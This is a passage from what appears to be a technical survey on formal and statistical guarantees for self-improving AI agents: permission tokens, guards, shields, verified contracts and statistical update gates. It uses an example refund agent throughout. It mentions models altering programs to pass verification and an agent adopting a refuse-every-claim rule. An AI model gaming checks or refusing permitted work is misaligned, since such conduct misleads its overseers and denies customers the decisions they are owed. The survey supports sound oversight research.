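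Every program the agent adds can use only tokens that the agent already holds. As in Lu's framework, the agent may get better at its work, but it can't affect anything new until a person extends its permissions.

### The theorems and what they assume

L3M's central guarantees are theorems about individual checks:

| Guarantee | Assumption or limit |
|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders | Covers the text of the path; links between folders are checked at run time |
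| When an agent creates a helper agent, the helper's grant never exceeds its own | Doesn't cover changes that a person later makes to a grant |
| The harness creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | A check during compilation, not a proof, ensures that other code can't create tokens |
| An agent and its helpers together can't exceed its budget | Covers one round of lending |
| An admitted program uses only admitted building blocks | Covers those it names directly; trusts the software that processes and runs it |
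| A second model always reviews an action if the harness can't undo it and no token limits it | Holds under the default review setting |
| The harness can restore a file to its state before a recorded edit | Assumes that the storage system, Git, returns what was saved |

The budget counts calls to the language model. If an agent has $p$ calls left, lends $c_1, \dots, c_n$ to its helpers and keeps $p'$, the theorem states that

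$$c_1 + \dots + c_n + p' \le p.$$

An agent with 100 calls that lends 30 and 50 therefore keeps at most 20.

Eisenach and colleagues also use formal proof to refute the plausible claim that every helper's grant lies within the grant a person originally wrote. The claim fails for the very first helper, because a helper legitimately receives access to its parent's workspace, which the original grant doesn't list. They prove instead that every helper's grant lies within the original grant plus the workspaces of all the agents in between.

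They don't claim a theorem for a whole session, meaning everything an agent does from start to finish. They argue that the separate checks together make the system safe, but they haven't proved it. No theorem covers the whole loading process either, and the claim that its three checks confine any program rests on the design and a set of tests. The theorems limit what an action can do but don't show that the agent should take it. A permitted edit can still be a bad one, and nothing proves that the agent's code is correct.

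### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work an agent can still do on Terminal-Bench, which gives agents computing tasks and grades the results with automatic tests. They chose 37 tasks and allowed three attempts at each. All configurations used Claude Opus 5. The comparison system, Claude Code, ran with its permission checks switched off.

| Configuration | Tasks solved in at least one attempt | Model calls per successful attempt |
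|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 |
| L3M with a shell, stalemates approved | 40.5% | 100.9 |
| L3M with a shell, stalemates rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 |
| L3M without a shell or self-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 |

A shell is a tool that runs any command the model types. Without it, the agent had only tools whose effects the harness can undo or whose access a token limits. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that these tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can, because the agent scored 27.0% without the shell and 41.7% with it. Measured by successful attempts, the fraction is just over half, with 18 without the shell and 34 with it. The 41.7% matches 15 out of 36 tasks but no whole number out of 37, so one task was probably missing from that run.

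Self-written programs made little difference. The gap between 24.3% and 27.0% amounts to one task, although five of the 18 successful attempts used such programs. Eisenach and colleagues hadn't adjusted the model's instructions to encourage it to use them.

When the second model reviewed shell commands, the agent solved about as many tasks as without review but needed roughly twice as many model calls. The two models could not agree on 2.4% of the reviewed commands. A person would normally decide these, but in the experiment a fixed setting approved or rejected them all.

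The gap between L3M and Claude Code is hard to interpret. Eisenach and colleagues attribute it to a harness that nobody has tuned yet. L3M completed many fewer tasks without the shell, but it was already well behind when it had the shell and no review, so the missing shell can't explain the whole gap. Claude Code may also have benefited from network access through its shell and from the choice of tasks, which an earlier Claude Code run had finished in a median of at most an hour.

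### Checking types while the model writes

L3M and LACUNA check a program after the model has written it, whereas the method in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) checks it as the model writes. Whenever the model proposes a token, the software determines whether the unfinished program can still be completed so that it passes the type check. If not, it discards the token and tries another. An ordinary type checker can't do this because it works only on complete programs.

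In one example, the model has to pass a number called `num` to `parseInt`, whose first argument must be text. `parseInt(num, 10)` is grammatical but fails the type check. The software searches for ways to convert a number to text, finds `num.toString()`, and lets the model continue only with code that makes such a conversion.

Mündler and colleagues tested six models on two standard sets of short TypeScript programming problems. When the models wrote new programs, the method reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on one set and 56.0% on the other. Enforcing only the grammar would have reduced them by at most 9.0% and 4.8%, since most of the errors concerned types. The number of working programs rose by only 3.5% on average when the models wrote new programs, and by 37.0% when they repaired programs that didn't compile. Writing a program took 39% longer on one set and 52% longer on the other.

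*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same method on the same six models and problem sets, and came to the opposite conclusion about working programs. The models produced more of them without the constraint in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, solved 82.3% of one problem set without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

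They attribute this to an incomplete type checker, which doesn't support calling a function that the program defines further down, though this is valid TypeScript. In one case, the model was about to call a function `isPalindrome` that it would have defined later. The checker blocked the name after its first letters, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests something else. The resulting program passed the type check but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until time ran out.

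The two studies also counted differently, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and applied the constraint only to the rest, to imitate a checker that supports the whole language. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program. When they used a complete checker for TOML, a simple format for settings files, they found that the constraint did help, by 2.5% for a large model and up to 54% for a small one.

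A sound type check on the finished script excludes the same violations as this method, so the owner of the refund agent doesn't need the method for her guarantee. If the check wrongly rejects a script, the agent can try again without having been steered into a worse one.

### Which refund rules would a type exclude?

The owner can turn the payment limit into types. Let $\mathrm{Approval}(c)$ be the type of approvals for claim $c$, and suppose that only the code that reads employees' records can create a value of this type. The payment function accepts either an amount of at most 500 dollars or a value of type $\mathrm{Approval}(c)$, and only this function can move money. Here is what happens to some rules that the agent might write:

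| New rule | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer whose last three claims succeeded counts as approved | Excluded | The rule can't create an approval |
| Pay regular customers through an outside payment service | Excluded | The agent has no network token |
| Choose the wording of a refusal by the fraud flag | Excluded | The flag is in a sealed container |
| Handle the oldest claims first | Admitted | Harmless |
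| Pay every claim of up to 500 dollars without looking at the photographs | Admitted | Each payment is within the limit |
| Open a five-dollar goodwill claim after every payment | Admitted | Each payment is within the limit |
| Refuse every claim | Admitted | Refusing takes no permission |

A budget like L3M's, but counted in dollars, would limit the damage from two of the harmful rules. If the payment token starts each day with 5,000 dollars and every payment reduces the balance, no set of rules can pay out more than that a day in small refunds, including rules the agent hasn't written yet. A budget wouldn't prevent the agent from refusing every claim, because permissions restrict what an agent does and can't make it do anything. They suit safety properties and, with sealed containers, confidentiality, but they can't guarantee that a customer gets a decision, let alone a fair one.

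The owner could also exclude the rule that ignores photographs by narrowing the types. The payment function might require a value of type $\mathrm{Qualifies}(c)$, which only R2 can create, and a second value showing that the account holder made the claim. If she keeps narrowing the types, she will eventually rebuild the small kernel from the previous section, which allows shortcuts but no new grounds for payment. Wider types let the agent discover useful rules that nobody thought of, but also adopt bad ones.

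Permissions can also limit how much a customer's letter influences the agent. Eisenach and colleagues describe a program that gives untrusted text to a helper without any permissions and asks it one question. The program treats any reply other than "yes" or "no" as "unclear". The refund agent could use such a program to ask whether a letter mentions damage in transit, although the answer may be wrong. Whatever the letter contains, at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information reach the agent, provided that it learns nothing from the timing or from failures.

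The narrowest types have the same weakness. A value of type $\mathrm{Damaged}(c)$ shows that the component that examines photographs returned "damaged". The compiler can prove that the agent never pays without such a value, but not that the television in the photograph is cracked.

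## What can be guaranteed while the learned parts keep changing?

Retraining changes the weights of the component that examines photographs, so a theorem about the old weights may be false for the new ones. The shop's owner can limit how the component changes or look for guarantees that hold whatever it learns.

### Freezing the model or approving its changes in advance

The most restrictive option is to stop the learning before approval. The shop trains the component, tests and verifies it, and then runs it with fixed weights. The shop can still train a copy on new photographs, but the copy has to pass the whole approval process before it replaces the original.

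In November 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people or work together with them, including those based on supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

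In a 2026 paper for a meeting of aviation authorities, EASA says the evidence has to show that a system works safely within a declared operational domain. This evidence includes verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in service). A model that kept learning in flight would become a new version with every update, so the evidence would apply to a version no longer in service.

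A proof about a frozen network remains valid, but the network can still become less accurate. If customers find new ways to fake a cracked screen, the network will make more mistakes even though nothing in it has changed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives manufacturers of medical devices more freedom. They can ask it to approve a range of future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan have three parts:

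- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing the changes;
- an assessment of their effects.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous version of these recommendations, explains how a plan works. The plan's protocol has to set the acceptance criteria in advance. If a change is in the plan and meets those criteria, the manufacturer can install it without another submission. Otherwise the manufacturer will probably need one. Software may install changes automatically, though the FDA suggests limiting what these updates can do. The FDA also advises manufacturers to include only a few specific changes that they can verify.

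One example in the webinar is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the system for speed, provided that the share of cancers it finds and the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unmarked both stay above fixed levels. After retraining, the system is 20% faster and statistically as accurate as before, so the manufacturer can install the new version. Later the manufacturer wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, which needs a new submission because the plan doesn't mention it.

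A fixed minimum gives some protection against drift, in which a gate accepts one update after another while the agent gets worse. If each version could be one percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points. The fixed minimum limits the total loss, at least for what the tests measure.

The owner could write a similar plan for the photograph component. It might allow monthly retraining on new claims and require a minimum accuracy on photographs withheld from training. She could also require a proof, for instance by having a verifier check after each round that suggested refunds stay within the 60% limit. Each new version would still have to meet these criteria before the shop could use it.

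### Guarding each action

Developers can retrain a learned component at any time without losing a guaranteed property if a guard outside the component enforces that property. Bloomfield and Rushby describe architectures in which the safety case for the whole system relies on such guards and assumes little or nothing about the learned parts. Each guard enforces a contract, which specifies the condition a component's outputs must meet when its inputs meet a given condition. If the learned component violates its contract, a simple fallback component, verified in advance, supplies the output instead.

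The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to controlling machines. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a rule for switching between them. The rule has to trigger the switch early enough for the simple controller to prevent an accident.

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs $20^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 40$ metres to stop. The learned controller makes a decision every half second and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If it accelerates at that rate for the next half second, the car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s, and the fallback then needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The switching rule therefore leaves the learned controller in charge only if the gap is more than 54.35 metres.

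Whatever the learned controller does in that half second, the fallback can still stop the car afterward. Repeating the check before each decision, with the current speed and gap, extends the proof to the whole drive. The proof depends on the brakes, the maximum acceleration and the time between decisions, but not on the learned controller's weights.

With a gap of 52 metres, this rule switches to the fallback. Coasting would still be safe, because the car would cover 10 metres in half a second and then need another 40 to stop. A shield is less strict because it judges each action separately. Researchers use shields mainly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes how Alshiekh and colleagues derive a shield from a safety specification and a simplified model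 of the environment.

If the model has finitely many states, the computation can start with the set $W_0$ of all states that don't violate the specification. It then repeatedly removes the states that leave no safe way out:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action leads into } W_k \text{ whatever the environment does} \,\}.$$

Eventually the set stops shrinking. In each state of the final set $W$, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to a state in $W$, and at least one such action always exists. A learner that starts in $W$ therefore never leaves it, even while it is still trying actions at random.

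Suppose the shop puts 5,000 dollars into the refund account every morning. Employees approve at most 2,000 dollars in large claims a day, which the refund agent must pay immediately. By noon the agent has spent 2,700 dollars on small refunds, and no large claims have arrived. Another small refund of 400 dollars would break no rule, but it would leave 1,900 dollars, which would be too little if employees then approved 2,000 dollars in large claims.

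Here $W$ contains the states in which the balance covers everything the employees can still approve that day. The shield permits a small refund of 250 dollars and delays the 400-dollar one until tomorrow. Paying a large claim reduces the balance and the amount employees can still approve by the same sum, so it can't take the agent out of $W$. A monitor that only blocked overdrafts would act too late, when the agent could no longer pay a required claim.

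A shield can also be too restrictive, preventing the learner from making progress towards its goal. Fulton and Platzer mention later work by Jansen and colleagues, who adapt the constraints when this happens.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a single execution and can only stop it. The monitor has to decide from what has happened so far, so the executions it lets through are those with no forbidden beginning, which is what defines a safety property. It can't enforce every safety property, because it must detect a violation in time and be able to prevent it.

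A fallback can do more than stop an execution. If the agent hasn't decided a claim an hour before a three-day deadline, the fallback can refuse the claim and tell the customer how to appeal. This guarantees a decision within three days, though the decision may not be a good one. A guard that monitors only one execution still can't guarantee confidentiality.

Guards also need information about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a self-driving car can hardly avoid using machine learning to detect other vehicles. They propose layers of guards, in which simpler systems guard those that use some machine learning, and the last layer consists of conventional components that engineers can verify. The refund agent's payment guard is easier to build because it needs only amounts and approval records. A guard that had to check whether a television was cracked would need a learned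 component.

### Updating the model of the world together with its proof

The guarantee for the car assumes that its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². On a wet road they might slow it at only 3 m/s², and the car would need about 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Fulton and Platzer developed a method for learning safely when the designers don't know in advance which model of the world is accurate.

Each model includes equations for how the world moves, a control program, a safety property and a formal proof that the program maintains it. A verification-preserving update takes a model and its proof and produces a new model with a new proof. For example, one update adds a disturbance to the equations and adjusts the control program's safety margins and the proof to allow for it. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, so the control program has to keep clear of the whole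 circle. These updates are easiest to make before the system runs, because they take a lot of computation.

The result is a set $M$ of models, each with a proof. While the system runs, it repeats two steps:

1. It removes from $M$ every model that contradicts what has just happened.
2. It chooses an action that is safe according to every model still in $M$.

Suppose $M$ contains three models of the car, in which full braking slows it at 3, 5 or 8 m/s². At first the car has to leave room for the weakest brakes. It then brakes once at full strength, with plenty of space, and slows down at 5 m/s². This rules out the other two models, so the car can now plan for a stopping distance of 40 metres instead of 67.

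Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never enters an unsafe state if $M$ contains an accurate model at the start. The accurate model never contradicts an observation, so it stays in $M$. Every action the system takes is therefore safe according to that model, and its safety proof applies to the real world because the model is accurate. The argument doesn't depend on how the system chooses among the permitted actions, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used.

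The theorem also assumes that some action is always safe according to every remaining model. Adding models makes it more likely that one of them is accurate, but it leaves the system fewer permitted actions, and possibly none. If no model is accurate, as on an icy road where the brakes achieve only 1 m/s², the observations may eliminate all three. The basic algorithm then permits every action, because when $M$ is empty, every action is trivially safe according to every model in it. An engineer would have to add a rule for that case, such as stopping the car.

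Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. An unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration and could change between training runs. Over 1,000 runs, the method had no safety violations, 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method, and more reward. The theorem predicts no violations when the set includes the right factor. The experiment still relied on unverified steps, since Fulton and Platzer translated the safety checks into Python by hand.

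The refund agent's shield assumes that employees approve at most 2,000 dollars of large claims a day. Suppose the owner adds models with limits of 3,000 and 4,000 dollars. A day with 2,500 dollars of approvals rules out the lowest limit, but the agent can still pay because it has reserved enough for the highest. No observation can rule out the 4,000-dollar limit, since any lower total is consistent with it. The agent will therefore have to reserve 4,000 dollars every morning unless the owner imposes a lower limit on her employees.

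### SEVerA: a contract for every model call

In all of these methods, people design the guard or the models. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, let a language model write the program that surrounds the learned parts, and then verify that program. The user supplies a specification, a library of trusted functions, some training examples and a reward that measures how well the agent does its task. SEVerA then goes through four stages:

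1. Ideation. A language model called the planner proposes the calls that the agent will make to learned models. For each call it writes a contract, a program that produces the prompt, and a fallback.
2. Search. The planner writes the agent's program, which may use learned models only through these guarded calls. The program is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
3. Verification. The verifier checks that every fallback meets its contract and that the whole program meets the user's specification. If a check fails, the planner receives the error and tries again.
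4. Learning. Training adjusts the weights of the learned models to increase the reward and to make their outputs meet the contracts more often.

SEVerA repeats the cycle and returns the verified agent with the highest reward. When the finished agent makes a guarded call, it samples an output from the model and checks it against the contract. If the output fails, the agent adds the failed conditions to the next prompt and retries. After five failures, it uses the fallback.

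The planner must write each contract so that a program can evaluate it on any particular output. Let $\Phi$ be the contract's condition on the input $x$, $\Psi$ its condition on the output, and $G_\theta$ the guarded call when the model has weights $\theta$. Banerjee and colleagues prove that

$$\forall \theta\; \forall x\; \bigl(\Phi(x) \rightarrow \Psi(x, G_\theta(x))\bigr).$$

The output either passed the check, so it satisfies $\Psi$, or came from the fallback, which the verifier has proved to satisfy $\Psi$ for every permitted input. $\Psi$ therefore holds for any weights $\theta$. The verifier uses only the contracts to check the rest of the program, so training can't invalidate that proof either.

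One of their examples is a search for an unknown formula $f$ from noisy data. The user knows that $f(x) \ge x^{0.8}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and that $f(x) \ge \sqrt{x}$ for larger $x$. The planner first proposes $f(x) = ax + b$, where small neural networks supply $a$ and $b$, and contracts keep both between 0 and 1. The verifier rejects this program because the networks could return 0 for both numbers. The planner then proposes

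$$f(x) = a\,x^{d}, \qquad 1 \le a \le 1.5, \qquad 0.5 \le d \le 0.8.$$

If $x$ is at most 1, then $x^d \ge x^{0.8}$, because a smaller exponent gives a larger result. If $x$ is at least 1, then $x^d \ge x^{0.5}$. Multiplying by $a \ge 1$ can't make either result smaller, so the program meets the specification for any numbers the networks return within their limits. If a network returns a number outside its limits, the fallback replaces it with the nearest permitted one. Training produces $a = 1.11$ and $d = 0.503$, which makes the learned formula very close to the true one, $\sqrt{1.23x}$.

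### How well the agents did

Banerjee and colleagues also tested SEVerA on three kinds of task for language models. In the Dafny tasks, the agent adds annotations, such as loop invariants, to a program so that the verifier can prove it correct. The contract forbids any other change, because models sometimes alter the program to make it easier to prove. The fallback returns the program unchanged. GSM-Symbolic contains school mathematics problems whose answers must be well-formed expressions. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent serves simulated customers, and every action must follow the company's rules.

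| Tasks | Test cases | Solved by SEVerA | Solved by the best earlier method | Violations by that method | Violations by the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 99 | 97.0% | 86.9% (DafnyBench agent) | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| DafnyBench | 707 | 89.1% | 81.6% (DafnyBench agent) | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 47 | 66.0% | 44.7% (CRANE) | 2.1% | 10.6% |
| Airline | 38 | 52.6% | 39.4% (Agent-C) | 0% | 68.4% |
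| Retail | 97 | 53.6% | 42.2% (Agent-C) | 0% | 76.3% |

SEVerA had no violations on any of these tasks. The numbers of test cases are the published totals minus the training sets, except for HumanEvalDafny, where this subtraction gives 102 cases but the percentages match 99.

Some of the test sets are very small. On the airline tasks, SEVerA solved 20 and Agent-C, a method with hand-written rule enforcement, solved 15, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Neither method had any violations on those tasks, so SEVerA's advantage there is in how many it solved. The gap is more convincing on HumanEvalDafny, with 96 programs against 86.

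Only the GSM-Symbolic and formula-search experiments tested whether the guarantee still holds after training. The Dafny tasks used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights Banerjee and colleagues couldn't change, and training on the long customer conversations would have been too expensive. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised the share of correct answers from 53.2% to 66.0%, with no violations before or after.

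Banerjee and colleagues argue that the specification also helps the planner find better agents, because it rules out shortcuts. Without it, the same search produced an agent that solved 84.8% of HumanEvalDafny with 5.1% violations, and 44.7% of the airline tasks with 25.5% violations. SEVerA's search can also fail to find a verified agent, as it did in 2 of 35 cases in the formula searches.

The zeros depend on a trusted base that includes Dafny's verifier, the tool that translates the verified program into Python, and the facts the user supplies about the library functions. If a contract is wrong, the agent will reliably enforce the wrong condition.

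### How often does the agent need its fallback?

An agent that always used its fallback would have no violations either. On HumanEvalDafny the fallbacks alone solve 5.1% of the tasks, and on GSM-Symbolic they solve none. The usefulness of a guarded call therefore depends on how often the model's own outputs pass.

If each try passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the agent needs the fallback after five tries with probability $(1-p)^5$. Suppose the refund agent's model proposes a decision for each claim, the contract enforces the payment limit and a fixed format, and the fallback passes the claim to an employee:

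| Pass rate per try | Average tries per claim | Fallbacks per 1,000 claims | Contract violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 328 | 0 |

Real tries are not independent, since SEVerA's retries include the earlier errors, which should help. On HumanEvalDafny, this feedback reduced fallback use from 9.1% to 5.1% of cases and raised the share of solved tasks from 88.8% to 97.0%.

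But some inputs are hard on every try. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone violated the HumanEvalDafny specification in 8.1% of cases. If every try were equally likely to fail, five failures in a row would occur less than once in 200,000 cases. Yet without feedback, the agent used the fallback in 9.1% of cases. This could be because the planner's contracts were stricter than the specification, or because the same few programs caused nearly all the failures. Across the five sets of tasks, the finished agents' fallback rate ranged from 2.1% on GSM-Symbolic to 21.6% on the airline tasks.

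Retraining can change these rates without affecting the proof. Suppose retraining makes the refund agent's model better at judging damage but worse at following the required format, and its pass rate falls from 60% to 20%. The agent still makes no unapproved payments above 500 dollars, but employees now have to decide 328 of every 1,000 claims instead of 10.

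## What do statistical guarantees offer in place of proof?

Suppose retraining has produced a new version of the refund agent, and the owner wants to know whether it decides more claims correctly than the old one. She can't prove this, because she has no premises about future customers, but she can test both versions on a sample of claims. She can then guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, she won't accept a version that is worse on average for claims like those in the sample, where $\delta$ is an error rate she chooses, such as 0.05. This is weaker than a proof, which would guarantee that she never accepts a worse version.

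This probability describes the procedure, since $\delta$ limits how often an unlucky sample leads to the wrong decision. It does not describe any particular accepted version, which either is better on average or isn't.

### A safety test on held-out data

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, gave this kind of guarantee a general form. They call their learning algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user writes a function $g$ that is positive when a learned solution behaves in some undesirable way, and sets $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the solution that algorithm $a$ learns from data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

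$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The algorithms in the paper split the data in two. They use the first part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test, then run the test on the second part. The test needs separate data because the candidate that scores best among many on one dataset may have done so partly by luck. If the test doesn't establish with enough confidence that $g \le 0$, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". For the refund agent, that would mean keeping the old version.

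*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the paper, states that nobody can guarantee in general that a machine learning algorithm will never behave undesirably. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website about this work, adds that an algorithm that required certainty could never act.

In one experiment, algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian algorithms kept the gap within the required 0.05. In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. The standard algorithm often chose a dosing rule that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never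 did so in 200 trials, and it found better rules from one to five months of data.

The guarantees in these two experiments are approximate. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with such guarantees quasi-Seldonian because they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that the average of a limited sample follows a bell curve exactly. The framework also does not protect against undesirable behaviour that the user never thought of.

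### One error budget for every update

The more useless updates an agent proposes, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by chance. If it proposes 100, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a preprint from October 2025 that they later revised, limit the error over the whole series. The original Gödel machine needs a formal proof before it rewrites itself, whereas theirs needs statistical evidence that the update raises a chosen score. Each update goes through four steps:

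1. The agent proposes changes and tries them out on development data as often as it likes.
2. The surrounding software freezes one candidate, the current version, the score and the rules of the test.
3. It reserves a share $\alpha_k$ of the total error $\delta$ for this test, where $k$ counts all tests so far, including failed ones.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh data, and installs the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for an error rate of $\alpha_k$. The share is spent even if the candidate fails.

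The agent can't change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

Let $H_k$ be the event that candidate $k$ is no better than the current version, and $A_k$ the event that the software accepts it. Whatever has happened earlier, a candidate that is no better passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$. The probability of ever accepting such a candidate is therefore

$$\Pr\Bigl(\bigcup_{k} (H_k \cap A_k)\Bigr) \;\le\; \sum_k \Pr(H_k \cap A_k) \;\le\; \sum_k \alpha_k \;\le\; \delta.$$

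The theorem covers an endless series of updates, even if the agent uses every earlier result to choose its next proposal. If the scoring method stays the same and the software installs exactly what it tested, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true average score never falls. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the score rises, since a gate that rejects every update also satisfies it.

### What the tenth update costs

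The shares must add up to at most $\delta$ however many updates there are. One possible choice is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

because $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6}$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first update gets 0.0304 and the tenth gets 0.0003.

Suppose each version of the refund agent scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. For each claim, the software subtracts the old version's score from the new one's, which gives $-1$, 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, lets the software accept if the average difference over $n$ claims is more than

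$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}}.$$

An observed gain of 0.05 means five more correct decisions per hundred claims. Setting the bound equal to 0.05 gives $n = 2\ln(1/\alpha_k)/0.05^2$, shown in the third column of the table below.

The fourth column is for planning. If the true gain is 0.05, about half of all samples will show a smaller gain, so the owner needs a larger sample to be reasonably sure of a pass. The column uses a formula from Wu and colleagues that gives a sufficient sample size, though a smaller one might also be enough.

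| Update | Error share | Claims needed if the observed gain is 0.05 | Claims for a 90% chance of passing if the true gain is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0304 | 2,800 | 9,200 |
| 10th | 0.0003 | 6,500 | 15,200 |
| 100th | 0.000003 | 10,200 | 20,700 |

The error share falls by a factor of 10,000 from the first update to the hundredth, but the required sample grows less than fourfold. The size of the gain matters more, since halving it quadruples the required sample. If the shop receives 200 claims a day, even the 6,500 claims needed for the tenth update take a month to arrive, and someone has to determine the correct decision for each.

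The owner also has to choose $n$ in advance. If she checked the average every evening and stopped the first time it passed, lucky streaks would let through too many bad updates.

Wu and colleagues also describe a test that allows repeated checks. The software starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it by $1 + 0.2X$ after each claim, where $X$ is the difference in scores. If the new version is no better, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ dollars is at most $\alpha_k$. For the first update, the software can accept the new version once the total reaches 33 dollars.

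### False acceptances, missed improvements and cost

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that calculates integrals and keeps changing how finely it divides the interval. Its score was the share of 36 problems that it solved within a given tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. Every gate except the last in this table first tried each change on eight randomly drawn problems:

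| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Trial, then a separate 5% test for each update | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Trial, then tests sharing a total error of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Testing prevented harmful updates, but sharing the error budget did not help further here. With a stricter tolerance, the short trial also made no mistakes, so the tests only added overhead.

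In a second simulation, the proposals were a random mixture of helpful, useless and harmful updates. The shared budget reduced the proportion of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates with no effect, which do little damage. It also missed more improvements. In the setting with the smallest gains, the gate with the shared budget accepted an average of 0.32 helpful updates per run, compared with 1.30 for separate tests.

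Each test in that simulation could use at most 512 observations. Under that limit, the tenth test would detect a gain of 0.10 only 4.6% of the time. Even the best possible test would detect it only 14.6% of the time, so the low detection rate is mostly due to a lack of data.

Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a real image classifier, for two updates. In the first test, only the new version was right on 3,941 of 25,000 randomly drawn images and only the old one was right on 954, so the software installed the new version. The second candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher on development images, but in its test only the candidate was right on 401 images and only the current version was right on 405, so the software rejected it. Two updates are too few to show whether the error rate holds over a long series. In the revised preprint, Wu and colleagues no longer count some earlier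 results as certified improvements, because the bounds they had plotted didn't support that claim.

The shrinking shares may eventually halt improvement. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers gates that screen updates by measured features, when safe and unsafe updates overlap in those features. In its example, a gate that may accept one unsafe update on average in a million proposals can accept at most about 87 safe ones, while a verifier that can prove half of the safe updates safe accepts 500,000.

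The example assumes that the gate has no more evidence about the millionth update than about the first. In the sample-size table above, later updates get more claims, so an update with a true gain of 0.05 keeps its 90% chance of passing. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit and note that it may not apply if the amount of evidence grows. The comparison also applies only to properties that a verifier can prove.

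### When the agent can enlarge what it learns

The confirmation test is applied to a finished version. We might also want to know in advance whether an agent that fits past claims well will do well on future ones. Wang, Dorchen and Jin study this for agents that can change the set of models they choose from in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025).

Suppose the refund agent approves a claim if a polynomial in the price is positive, and refuses it otherwise. With a polynomial of degree 9, it can reproduce any decisions on ten claims with different prices, even decisions made by tossing a coin. A perfect fit to ten claims is therefore no evidence that the polynomial will decide an eleventh correctly. If the agent may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can perfectly fit any number of such claims.

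The capacity of a set of models, or VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable, it is $d+1$. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all models that the agent could reach through its own changes. Wang and colleagues prove that a single sample size can guarantee near-best learning from $\mathcal{G}$ for every distribution of cases if and only if $\mathcal{G}$ has finite capacity.

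If the capacity is $K$, a classical theorem covers all models in $\mathcal{G}$ at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no model's error on $m$ random examples differs from its true error by more than a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

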